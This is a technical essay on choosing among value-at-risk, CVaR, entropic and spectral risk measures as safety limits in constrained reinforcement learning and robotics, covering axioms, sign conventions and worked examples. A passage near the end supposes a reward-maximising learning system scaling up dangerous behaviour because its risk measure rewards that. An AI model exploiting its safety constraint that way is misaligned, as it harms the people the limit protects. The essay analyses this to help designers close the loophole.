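# Choosing among VaR, CVaR, entropic and spectral risk measures for safety constraints

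## Risk measures as limits on a system's possible costs

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The idea comes from finance, where banks and insurance companies need to know how much money to hold against possible losses. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024) traces its spread from there into engineering design, defence planning and machine learning. A designer or regulator can use the number as a safety limit for a robot or learning system by setting a maximum and keeping any system that exceeds it out of service. Different rules give different numbers for the same system, so the choice of rule determines which dangerous behaviour the limit allows. The main options are value-at-risk (VaR), conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the entropic risk measure and the family of spectral risk measures.

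### A reward to maximise, a cost to limit

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A delivery robot, for example, might earn reward for each parcel it drops off. Harm is measured separately. Each step of a run can add a cost, and Z is the run's total cost. The system chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, π. Because chance affects every run, the same policy can produce a different Z each time. Each policy therefore has a distribution of costs, the possible values of Z and their probabilities.

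Most methods for safe reinforcement learning then solve the following problem, where R is the total reward of a run, E stands for the expected value (the mean) and d is a budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[Z] \le d$$

A constrained Markov decision process requires the mean of a cost Z to stay within a budget d. A risk measure ρ can replace the mean, so that the constraint becomes ρ(Z) ≤ d. The designer then has to choose the measure, its parameter, and the budget.

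They also have to decide whether Z discounts later costs. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) discount later costs when the limit is on CVaR, as an investor would. When the limit is on the probability of failure, they count all costs in full, arguing that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

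### What a limit on the mean lets through

A limit on mean cost can allow runs that far exceed the budget, because low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it meets a budget of 25, although one run in ten costs four times the budget. *SteinGate* (2026) likewise objects that enough uneventful runs can offset a rare catastrophe, and *BCPPO* (2026) keeps the limit on the mean but adds a further penalty, partly because the mean does not control the tail.

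Training a policy to keep its mean cost within a budget does not ensure that it avoids rare, very costly runs. A common technique, Lagrangian relaxation, subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the gap between mean cost and budget, and raises the penalty's weight while the mean exceeds the budget. Because the weight responds only to this gap, two policies with the same mean cost receive the same correction, even if one spreads its cost evenly across runs and the other concentrates it in a few.

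Tetteh and Fleming measured the effect in simulation. They tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, running each finished policy for 100 episodes and comparing the mean cost with the average cost of the ten worst episodes. The budget was again 25. On one task, constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19, within budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. In a later experiment on another task, a controller they had built had a mean cost of 20, and its worst tenth averaged 204.

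The broader finding, that the worst tenth cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, is weaker evidence against the mean than it looks. In eight of the nine pairings of algorithm and task, the mean was over budget too, so an ordinary mean limit would have caught them. The ninth is the policy with the mean cost of 19, which earned a return of only 2.9 while three of its rivals earned about 25. The controller with the worst-tenth cost of 204 earned a return of roughly zero. The runs show that a mean within budget gives no assurance about the tail, but no capable policy in these navigation tasks met a mean limit while its worst tenth exceeded the budget.

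The mean is meaningful, according to Royset, when a decision repeats many times, when only average performance matters, and when the assumed probabilities are accurate enough to get the average right.

Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean cost can fail to distinguish decisions with different worst cases, because the standard deviation treats costs below the mean the same way as costs above it. Royset gives an example of two decisions whose costs have the same mean and standard deviation, even though the cost can reach 1 under one decision and never exceeds 1/3 under the other. Designers can also keep the mean and inflate the large costs by hand until the system behaves cautiously. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, call this "cost function hacking" and warn that a robot can behave irrationally if the designer does it carelessly.

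### What a limit on the worst case forbids

The opposite extreme is to require that no possible run exceed the budget. This closes the loophole but can be too restrictive. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of an autonomous car that stays in the garage because its goal is never to crash. If every policy that moves the car has some chance, however small, of a crash costing more than d, only the policies that leave it parked satisfy the limit.

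This happens partly because the worst case ignores probability, so a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as one with an even chance. The worst case is also infinite under many ordinary models. Royset points out that this is true when the cost has a normal or exponential distribution, so no finite budget admits the policy.

In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first part of the plan. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) describes the two classical ways of making it safe. Robust control assumes that disturbances stay within a bounded set and plans for the worst of them, which gives strong guarantees but often leads to overly cautious driving. Stochastic control is less cautious because it only limits the probability of a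 violation, but it doesn't account for what happens in the rare cases that the limit allows.

Like the mean, the worst case is the right tool in some situations. Royset recommends it when there is too little information to build a probability distribution, and Majumdar and Pavone accept it for low-level tasks such as keeping a machine on a planned trajectory. In most other cases, a designer wants a number that is sensitive to rare disasters but still accounts for how rare they are.

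### Quantiles and the four measures

All but one of the four measures work with quantiles. Line up a policy's possible costs from best to worst. The v-quantile is the cost reached once a share v of the total probability has gone by. With F(z) for the probability that Z is at most z,

$$F^{-1}(v) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge v\}$$

For the policy that costs 100 in one run out of ten, the 0.8-quantile of the cost is 0 and the 0.95-quantile is 100. The tail level α is the share of worst outcomes that a limit applies to, so α = 5% means the worst one in twenty runs.

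VaR is the smallest cost that the system exceeds with probability at most α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\} = F^{-1}(1-\alpha)$$

VaR is a single point of the cost distribution, the point where the tail begins. Engineers more often see a limit on VaR written as an equivalent chance constraint, which limits the probability that cost exceeds a threshold.

CVaR is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes:

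$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

It reads the whole tail, gives every part of it the same weight, and ignores how the remaining outcomes are arranged.

The entropic risk measure has no tail level. In its place stands a risk-aversion parameter θ > 0:

$$\rho_\theta(Z) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln E\left[\exp(\theta Z)\right]$$

It reads every outcome, with a weight that grows exponentially in the size of the cost.

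A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles:

$$\rho_\varphi(Z) = \int_0^1 \varphi(v)\,F^{-1}(v)\,dv$$

The weights φ(v) must be non-negative, integrate to 1 and never fall as v rises. The measure is a weighted average of the outcomes ranked by how bad they are, and the designer chooses how much to emphasize the worst ones. CVaR is the special case in which φ equals 1/α over the worst share α of outcomes and zero elsewhere, and the mean is the case in which φ equals 1 throughout.

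CVaR and the entropic measure both range from the mean to the worst case. CVaR equals the mean at α = 100% and approaches the maximum as α shrinks to zero. The entropic measure approaches the mean for very small θ and the worst case for very large θ, as Petrik (2023) notes for the version with rewards in *Safe RL*, a set of summer-school lectures. VaR also reaches the worst case as its tail level goes to zero, according to the appendix to *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026). No tail level makes VaR equal the mean for every distribution; at α = 50% it is the median.

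Royset requires a risk measure to assign a cost that is certain its own value, so that a sure cost of 7 has a risk of 7. All four formulas meet this requirement, and their results are in the same units as the cost, so a designer can compare them directly with a budget. A probability of failure is not a risk measure in this sense. Majumdar and Pavone describe risk as the size of the deposit that an imaginary Robot Certification Agency would demand before a robot may operate, to cover the costs the robot might cause.

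Because these risk measures have the same units as the cost, it is easy to change the measure and keep the same budget. Tetteh and Fleming do this deliberately, limiting the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes to 25, the benchmark's limit for the mean. This is a much stricter limit, because the average of the worst tenth can never be lower than the overall average.

### Signs and tail levels differ between papers

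Anyone who takes a formula from the literature has to check whether it is written for losses or gains. Finance and actuarial science use both, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes, and so does machine learning. Petrik works with returns, where higher is better, so his VaR of −1.2 at level 0.2 means that the return is at least −1.2 in 80% of cases. With returns, the dangerous tail is on the left, CVaR lies below VaR instead of above it, and a safety limit sets a minimum instead of a maximum. The weights of a spectral measure also reverse direction, so they must never increase in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025), which uses returns. A formula for returns can be applied to a cost Z by substituting −Z and flipping the sign of the result.

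The other thing to check is whether α stands for the tail or for everything except the tail. The symbol varies even between works that agree on the sign:

| Work | Z is a | The worst 5% is |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and Pavone | cost | α = 0.05 |
| Tetteh and Fleming | cost | α = 0.05 |
| Royset | cost | α = 0.95 |
| Eom and Ersal | cost | α = 0.95 |
| Petrik | return | α = 0.05 |

Notation varies even within a single author's work. The 2015 paper on percentile criteria by Chow and colleagues has the factor 1/(1−α) in its formula for CVaR, so the tail probability is 1−α. The same paper then uses α for the cost threshold in its chance constraint and β for the permitted probability, after using β for the cost ceiling a few lines earlier. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015), which has the same first and last authors, uses the factor 1/α, so α is the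 tail probability itself. The factor is a better guide to the convention than the surrounding prose, which is sometimes imprecise about which tail is meant.

Confusing the two conventions for the CVaR level can disable a limit without any visible error. Suppose an engineer wants to limit the average over the worst 10% of runs and copies "CVaR at level 0.9" from a paper in which 0.9 is one minus the tail share. If the engineer's software treats the level as the tail share itself, it averages the worst 90% of runs. For the policy with ten runs at 100 and ninety at zero, it returns 1,000 divided by 90, or about 11, instead of 100, so the policy passes a budget of 25 that it should fail.

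There is a smaller nuisance over names. CVaR also goes by expected shortfall, average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk and, in Royset's survey, superquantile.

From here on, Z is always a cost, so higher is worse, and α is always the share of worst outcomes.

### Two policies with the same mean

Two simple policies show how the measures differ. Policy A has a cost of 20 with probability 5% and zero otherwise. Policy B has a cost of 100 with probability 1% and zero otherwise. Both have a mean cost of 1. Assume they earn the same reward.

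Over 1,000 runs, A causes about 50 incidents that cost 20 each and B causes about ten that cost 100 each, so both have an expected total cost of 1,000. A limit on the mean must therefore accept both or reject both. A worst-case limit of at least 20 but less than 100 accepts A and rejects B, and it would still reject B if the probability of the large cost fell from one in a hundred to one in a billion.

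Which of them a safety limit should reject depends on how the operator judges incidents and what the costs represent. A does harm five times as often, so an operator who counts every incident as a failure has reason to reject it. Each of B's incidents is five times as bad, which matters a great deal if a cost of 20 is a repair bill and a cost of 100 is an injury.

One could also object that if the figures 20 and 100 already express how bad the two harms are, the policies are equally bad, and a limit that favors one of them counts severity twice. This objection is serious, and it may be correct for a system that runs a great many times on well-known odds. Royset gives reasons for not accepting it in every case. Some decisions are made only once or a few times, too few for costs to settle near the long-run average. People may also reject a very poor outcome even when excellent ones elsewhere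 make up for it, as they do with driverless cars. And the probabilities come from a model that may be wrong. B's mean is 1 only if the chance of its large cost is 1%; if the chance is actually 2%, the mean doubles. For A, the same error of one percentage point moves the mean from 1 to 1.2.

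## Deciding which axioms the measure must satisfy

Designers and regulators can first agree on the axioms, or general properties, that a risk measure must satisfy and then check which measures satisfy them, rather than comparing measures policy by policy. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms for finance in 1999. Majumdar and Pavone applied these to robots and added two more. They defend each of the six by asking how the Robot Certification Agency could sensibly set a deposit. Their case rests on these thought experiments and a few small numerical examples, and it assumes that all costs are measured in money.

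### The four axioms of coherence

Monotonicity requires that if a cost Z is no greater than a cost Z′ in every possible outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A popular measure in robotics, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, violates this axiom. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 under four equally likely disturbances with one that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The second controller costs more under the first disturbance and the same under the others. With a multiple of 1, however, the mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first controller and about 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimised this measure would pick the second because its costs are less spread out.

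Translation invariance requires that ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for any fixed amount c. A guaranteed cost of 50, such as a licence fee, adds exactly 50 to the deposit. The axiom also lets a designer move the budget inside the measure, because ρ(Z) ≤ d is the same condition as ρ(Z − d) ≤ 0. Theorists can therefore study only a budget of zero and still cover every other budget.

Most of the debate about the axioms concerns positive homogeneity, which requires that ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for every β > 0. For example, multiplying all the costs by ten must multiply the risk by ten.

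Subadditivity requires that ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Majumdar and Pavone interpret this to mean that running two robots together is at most as risky as running them separately, because one can make up for the other's failure. They add that the axiom promotes redundancy. Subadditivity also lets a regulator bound the risk of a whole system using the risks of its parts. If a machine's drive system has a risk of 10 and its arm a risk of 15, the whole machine has a risk of at most 25. Without that guarantee, an operator could reduce its measured risk by splitting a system into parts and submitting each for approval separately. Financial firms have the same incentive to split their positions. Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, describe earlier work by Wang that measures regulatory arbitrage by how far the risk of a whole position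 can exceed the summed risks of its pieces.

A measure that satisfies all four axioms is coherent.

### Comonotone additivity and law invariance

Two costs Z and Z′ are comonotone if, from one outcome to another, neither falls when the other rises. For such costs, Majumdar and Pavone require that ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Suppose two delivery robots both skid on ice and do well on dry roads. Running the second gives no protection against the failure of the first, so the operator should get no discount on the combined deposit.

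Law invariance requires the measure to assign the same risk to any two costs with the same distribution. Suppose sunshine and rain are equally likely. If one robot costs 1 in sunshine and 10 in rain, and another costs 10 in sunshine and 1 in rain, the measure must assign both the same risk. Law invariance also lets a regulator judge a system from a record of its run costs, without knowing the circumstances of each run. But the measure then treats a crash outside a school like a crash on an empty road unless the designer has given them different costs.

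The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the averages of CVaR over different tail levels. Majumdar and Pavone equate these with the spectral measures and recommend them for robotics in general.

### Which measures satisfy which axioms

The table includes the mean plus upper semideviation, which takes the mean and adds a multiple (at most 1 here) of a spread computed only from costs above the mean.

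| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive | Comonotone additive | Law invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Spectral | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
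| Mean plus upper semideviation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mean plus variance | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |

This table differs in one place from Majumdar and Pavone's, which lists only law invariance for the mean plus variance. That measure is also translation invariant, because adding a constant to a cost raises its mean by that constant and leaves its variance unchanged.

The mean and the worst case satisfy every axiom, although the previous examples gave good reasons not to use either as a general safety limit. The axioms rule out certain kinds of inconsistency but do not determine how cautious a measure should be.

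The entropic measure fails three of the axioms for a single reason. Its definition implies that

$$\rho_\theta(\beta Z) = \beta\,\rho_{\beta\theta}(Z)$$

so doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling the answer and also doubling the risk-aversion parameter θ. Take an even chance of a cost of 0 or 1, with θ = 1. The entropic risk is 0.62. If the possible cost is 2 instead of 1, the risk is 1.43, which is more than twice 0.62. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) uses an even bet of this kind to show that the measure is not coherent. The same numbers break the other two axioms, since 2Z is Z + Z and any cost is comonotone with itself.

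The entropic measure does satisfy a weaker condition, convexity:

$$\rho(\lambda Z + (1-\lambda)Z') \le \lambda\rho(Z) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Z') \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

A risk measure is convex if the risk of a weighted average of two exposures is never greater than the same weighted average of their risks. Positive homogeneity and subadditivity together imply convexity, so every coherent measure is convex, though some convex measures are not coherent.

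Even without subadditivity, convexity lets the regulator bound the risk of the whole machine by assessing each part with its costs doubled. If Z and Z′ are the costs of the two parts, setting λ to one half gives ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ½ρ(2Z) + ½ρ(2Z′). For the entropic risk measure, the doubling is unnecessary when the two costs are independent, because the risk of the whole is then the sum of the risks of the parts.

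### Coherent risk as a worst expected cost

Coherence has a second meaning that is easier to connect with safety. When there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent measure has the form

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_q[Z]$$

where 𝒬 is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the outcomes and E_q is the mean computed with distribution q. To find the risk, imagine an adversary who may replace the model's probabilities with any others in 𝒬 and who picks the ones that make the mean cost highest. Majumdar and Pavone use the name "risk envelope" for the set.

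For CVaR, 𝒬 contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as the model does. Policy B costs 100 with probability 1%. At α = 10%, the adversary can multiply that probability by ten, which gives a mean cost of 10, equal to B's CVaR. A limit on CVaR at α = 10% is therefore a limit on the mean that still holds if a crash is ten times as likely as the model predicts.

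This partly answers the worry that the probabilities behind a mean may be wrong. The size of 𝒬 depends on the designer's choice of α, not on evidence about how wrong the model is. An outcome with zero probability under the model still has zero probability after the adversary multiplies it by ten, so CVaR gives no protection against kinds of failure that the model leaves out entirely.

Convex measures have a similar form. Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, work with measures of the type

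$$\rho(Z) = \sup_{q}\left\{E_q[Z] - a(q)\right\}$$

in which the adversary may choose from a wider range of distributions but pays a penalty a(q), which reflects how seriously to take each one. For the entropic measure, the penalty is 1/θ times the relative entropy between q and the model, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021), in *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, trace this version to the economists Hansen and Sargent, who used it for decision makers who distrust their own model.

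The penalty explains why the two kinds of measure respond differently to scale. Multiplying all the costs by ten makes every expected cost ten times as large. Under a coherent measure, the adversary's best choice stays the same, so the risk is exactly ten times as large. Under the entropic measure, the penalty for each distribution doesn't grow with the costs, so the adversary chooses a more extreme distribution and the risk rises by more than a factor of ten.

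### Subadditivity in low-level control

Majumdar and Pavone think that four of their axioms (monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and law invariance) should arguably hold in any robotics application. They are less sure about subadditivity and comonotone additivity when the cost comes from low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot whose cost is the sum of a penalty for leaning its torso away from the vertical and another for letting its gaze drift from a target. The robot has only one body and cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the sum of the two separate risks refers to. They leave open whether to drop or replace the two axioms for such tasks.

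The doubt about subadditivity seems justified for low-level control tasks. Subadditivity is useful when someone could run, insure or approve the parts of a system separately, and a robot's gaze would not be approved separately from the rest of its behavior. Since subadditivity is the only one of the six axioms that VaR fails, the axioms alone give no reason to prefer CVaR to VaR in these tasks. A designer who still prefers CVaR has to argue that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold.

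### The dispute over positive homogeneity

Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity by arguing that multiplying all costs by the same number is just a change of units, so the deposit should change in the same proportion. If costs are converted from dollars to cents, a deposit of 500 should become 50,000.

This is correct as a point about units, but it doesn't count against the entropic measure, which gives consistent answers as long as the designer also converts θ. However, the same formula also describes a system whose exposure has actually grown. Suppose an operator runs ten identical robots, and a software fault makes all of them fail in the same conditions. The total cost is 10Z, and no units have changed. (If the robots failed independently, their failures would rarely coincide and the total would not be 10Z.) Positive homogeneity requires the risk of the faulty fleet to be exactly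 ten times that of one robot.

In finance, the objection to positive homogeneity began with liquidity. A bank that holds ten times as many shares may lose more than ten times as much in a crisis, because selling them pushes the price down. According to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, Föllmer and Schied introduced convex measures for this kind of reason, so that ρ(λZ) could exceed λρ(Z) when λ is large. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, face the same problem. Castagnoli and colleagues cite work by Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan, which found that a clearing house's deposits must grow faster than the position to cover the cost of unwinding it after a default.

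The original defenders of positive homogeneity started from the same observation. Castagnoli and colleagues recount that Artzner and his co-authors argued from liquidity that ρ(λZ) must be at least λρ(Z) for λ > 1. But they also required subadditivity, which implies that ρ(2Z) = ρ(Z + Z) is at most 2ρ(Z). Together, the two requirements force equality. The dispute is therefore about whether to give up subadditivity, and Castagnoli and colleagues think that keeping it tends to hide the effects of concentrating risk.

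Defenders of coherence have a good reply to the liquidity argument. If ten simultaneous crashes are more than ten times as bad as one, perhaps because they overwhelm the ambulance service, the designer should assign them a cost greater than 10Z. It is then no longer obvious that the risk measure should add a further penalty for size.

Castagnoli and colleagues propose keeping only the inequality ρ(λZ) ≥ λρ(Z) for λ > 1, together with monotonicity, translation invariance and a risk of zero for a cost of zero. They call such measures star-shaped. VaR, CVaR and the entropic measure are all star-shaped, so the property doesn't help much with choosing between them. It is useful when several people have to agree on a limit. If each member of a safety board proposes a convex measure and the board adopts the median of the resulting risk values, the combined measure is star-shaped, though typically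 not convex.

### When gains offset losses

A more serious objection to positive homogeneity applies even when every cost is correct. It arises when the constrained cost can be negative because it includes gains as well as harm.

An activity gains 2 with probability 99.9% and loses 10 with probability 0.1%, so its cost Z is −2 or 10. Losses of 10 make up a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes, and gains of 2 make up the rest. The CVaR at 1% is therefore 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. The next table shows what happens when the operator scales the activity up.

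| Size | Largest possible loss | CVaR at 1% | Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 50 | −4 | −6.6 |
| 10 | 100 | −8 | 31 |
| 100 | 1,000 | −80 | 931 |

The activity appears safer under CVaR as it gets larger. Its CVaR meets a limit of zero at every size, including size 1,000, where there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000. Moderate growth also lowers the activity's entropic risk, but that risk exceeds its limit from a size of about 6.6 onwards.

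If a regulator lowers the CVaR limit from zero to −100, the activity fails at size 1 but passes at size 125, so tightening the limit pushes the operator to take more risk.

Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, call such an opportunity a ρ-arbitrage, which they define as a trade that costs nothing to enter, has a risk of at most zero according to ρ, and has some chance of a gain. Unlike an ordinary arbitrage, which cannot lose money, a ρ-arbitrage may lose a lot. If X is a ρ-arbitrage and Y is the trader's existing portfolio, subadditivity and positive homogeneity give ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) for any λ ≥ 0. The trader can therefore add any amount of X without raising the measured risk.

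Armstrong and Brigo consider a trader with limited liability, who keeps the gains and ignores the losses. They show that a limit on a coherent measure ρ, whatever its value, restricts how much this trader can expect to make if and only if the market contains no ρ-arbitrage.

The same sequence of trades drives expected utility to minus infinity for a risk manager whose dissatisfaction grows more than proportionally with the loss, provided the relevant averages exist. A limit on that manager's expected utility works better because, in a market with finitely many assets, linear prices and finite mean payoffs, it fails only if there is an ordinary arbitrage.

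The theorem about coherent limits assumes that the trader can buy any quantity at a fixed price, so it doesn't show how common such opportunities are. The evidence on that is mixed. Armstrong and Brigo calculate that when returns are normally distributed, a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR at 1% requires an expected excess return of more than 2.665 standard deviations, which they consider unrealistic over a year or less. They expect one at every tail level in the Black–Scholes model, a standard option-pricing model in which traders can construct any payoff. For options on the S&P 500 share index, they found that the answer depended heavily on the probability model. CVaR limits failed even at very low tail levels under some plausible heavy-tailed models fitted to market data.

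Herdegen and Khan (2020) use the term slightly differently, for a market in which every portfolio can be replaced by one with a higher expected return and no more risk, or with less risk and no lower expected return. They assume a single period and frictionless trading. Under those conditions, this happens in some market without ordinary arbitrage for every positively homogeneous and translation-invariant measure except the worst case. If returns are normal and the best available expected excess return is 2.5 standard deviations, it happens at tail levels of about 1.6% and above, which include the 2.5% used in the Basel III banking rules.

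A robot's speed, payload and operating hours are all limited, so the infinite version of the problem does not arise for a single machine. The assumption of limited liability carries over better. A learning system that maximises reward subject to a safety limit has the same incentives as Armstrong and Brigo's trader, because harm affects its choices only through the limit. If scaling up a dangerous behaviour also lowers the measured risk, the system has an incentive to scale it up as far as the hardware allows.

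### Sensitivity to large losses

Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, turn the complaint into a property that a designer can ask for. In terms of costs, a measure is sensitive to large losses if, for every Z that has some chance of being positive, there is a size beyond which the risk is positive:

$$P(Z > 0) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(\lambda Z) > 0 \text{ for all sufficiently large } \lambda$$

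The property allows small exposures with a chance of loss, but requires that they become unacceptable once they grow large enough. The stricter alternative, in which ρ(Z) > 0 whenever any loss is possible, would require a bank to be certain of staying solvent. Herdegen and colleagues reject it because the bank's customers would have to pay for the extra safety through higher fees.

Under positive homogeneity the two requirements are the same, because the sign of ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) does not depend on λ. An exposure that is acceptable at one size is therefore acceptable at every size. Herdegen and colleagues conclude that the worst case is the only measure that is positively homogeneous, translation invariant and sensitive to large losses, provided the costs considered can include fixed gains. VaR, CVaR and all spectral measures short of the worst case are positively homogeneous, so by this result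 none of them is sensitive to large losses.

The entropic measure passes when costs are bounded. By the scaling formula, the risk per unit of exposure is ρ_θ(λZ)/λ = ρ_{λθ}(Z), which approaches the largest possible cost as λ grows. If that cost is positive, the risk becomes positive once λ is large enough. In the table above, the largest loss is 10 per unit, and the risk per unit is already 9.3 at size 100.

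Herdegen and Khan (2022) show why a financial regulator might insist on sensitivity to large losses. They consider convex, translation-invariant risk measures that are always finite and meet a technical continuity condition. Such a measure rules out unlimited return with ever-lower measured risk in every market without ordinary arbitrage if and only if it is sensitive to large losses. They also propose Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, a modified version of CVaR that has this sensitivity and is no harder to compute.

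Someone who sets limits for robots has less reason to abandon CVaR, because most of the damage comes from the gains.

### Keeping reward out of the safety cost

Without the gain of 2, the activity in the example has a loss of 0 with probability 99.9% and 10 with probability 0.1%. Its CVaR at 1% is then 1, rising to 10 at size 10 and 100 at size 100. With a budget of 5, the activity satisfies the constraint only up to size 5.

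This is true of pure losses in general, meaning costs that are never negative and sometimes positive. Such a cost has a positive mean, and CVaR is never below the mean, so its CVaR is also positive. Positive homogeneity then helps, because it makes CVaR grow in proportion to exposure and eventually exceed any fixed budget. Herdegen and colleagues confirm that CVaR is sensitive to large pure losses.

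VaR ignores the size of sufficiently rare losses. In the example, the loss has a probability of 0.1%, so the VaR at 1% is zero whether the loss is 10 or 10 million. Removing the gains fixes CVaR but does not make VaR sensitive to the size of the loss.

The practical rule for designers is to keep reward out of the safety cost and ensure that the cost never falls below zero. Safe reinforcement learning usually starts with reward and cost separate, but designers can easily mix them again by accident. For example, a credit for every kilometre without an incident is a negative cost that grows with activity, and so is a deduction for delivery time saved. A fixed deduction does less harm because, by translation invariance, the designer can cancel it by lowering the budget by the same amount.

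Herdegen and colleagues also give an ethical reason for the rule. Gains and losses occur in different outcomes, and often to different people. A bank's creditors don't share in its surplus, so a larger surplus in good years should not excuse a worse default in bad ones. Similarly, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot gets no share of the fees from successful deliveries.

Even with pure costs, a positively homogeneous measure can fail to limit the size of an accident if the budget grows with the exposure. Suppose a regulator allows a fleet a CVaR of 1 per robot. If a common fault causes the same loss Z for each of n robots, the constraint is nρ(Z) ≤ n, where ρ is CVaR. This simplifies to ρ(Z) ≤ 1 for every n, so if one robot meets the constraint, a fleet of any size does too. To limit the size of an accident involving all the robots, the regulator has to set a fixed budget for the whole fleet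 or use a measure such as the entropic one, under which the risk per robot rises as the fleet grows.

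## Limiting the probability of failure with VaR and chance constraints

VaR fails only one of the six axioms, and a limit on it is easy to explain to someone unfamiliar with risk measures. For example, "No more than one run in fifty may use more energy than the battery holds" is a limit on VaR.

### Why the two limits are the same

Write ℓ for the highest acceptable cost, which plays the role of the budget d. A chance constraint requires that P(Z > ℓ) ≤ α. VaR is the smallest z for which P(Z > z) ≤ α. Raising z can only lower P(Z > z), so every threshold at or above VaR meets this condition and every threshold below VaR fails it. Therefore

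$$P(Z > \ell) \le \alpha \iff \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le \ell$$

The designer has to set both ℓ and α, and the choice of α can decide which of two policies passes. Suppose policy A has a cost of 20 in 5% of runs, policy B has a cost of 100 in 1% of runs, and both have zero cost otherwise. At α = 5%, both have a VaR of zero. At α = 1%, A has a VaR of 20 and B still has a VaR of zero, so setting ℓ = 10 rejects only A. At α = 0.5%, the VaRs are 20 and 100, so setting ℓ = 50 rejects only B.

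### When failure is all-or-nothing

Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as hitting an obstacle. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives the examples of a margin call, when a broker demands more collateral from a trader, and a robot destroying one of its own components.

Suppose a failure always costs 1, a success costs 0, and the policy fails with probability p. The table shows the value of each measure and the budget that allows a failure probability of at most 1%.

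| Measure | Value | Budget equivalent to p ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | 0.01 |
| VaR, α = 1% | 0 if p ≤ 1%, otherwise 1 | anything from 0 to just below 1 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | min(1, p/0.05) | 0.2 |
| Entropic, θ = 1 | ln(1 + 1.718p) | 0.017 |
| Spectral, φ(v) = 2v | 2p − p² | 0.0199 |

None of these values decreases as p increases, so a policy that fails more often never gets a lower risk value. Each budget also accepts exactly the same policies, so the choice of measure affects only how the limit is worded, and the chance constraint is the clearest wording.

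Limiting the probability of failure is enough only if every failure is equally severe. "Collision", for example, might cover both scraping a kerb and hitting a cyclist. A designer can set a separate chance constraint for each level of severity, such as allowing scrapes in 1% of runs and injuries in 0.001%. This works as long as all failures in the most severe category are equally bad, because the constraints don't limit severity above the highest threshold.

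### What happens beyond the threshold

VaR ignores the size of sufficiently rare losses, so policy B would still have a VaR of zero at α = 5% if its rare loss were a million instead of 100.

Minimising VaR can lead to choosing the more dangerous option. Majumdar and Pavone compare two costs under three outcomes with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first cost is 1, 2 or 3, and the second is 1, 1.99 or ten billion. At α = 30%, the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised VaR would choose the second to save 0.01 in the middle outcome. CVaR at the same level is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second.

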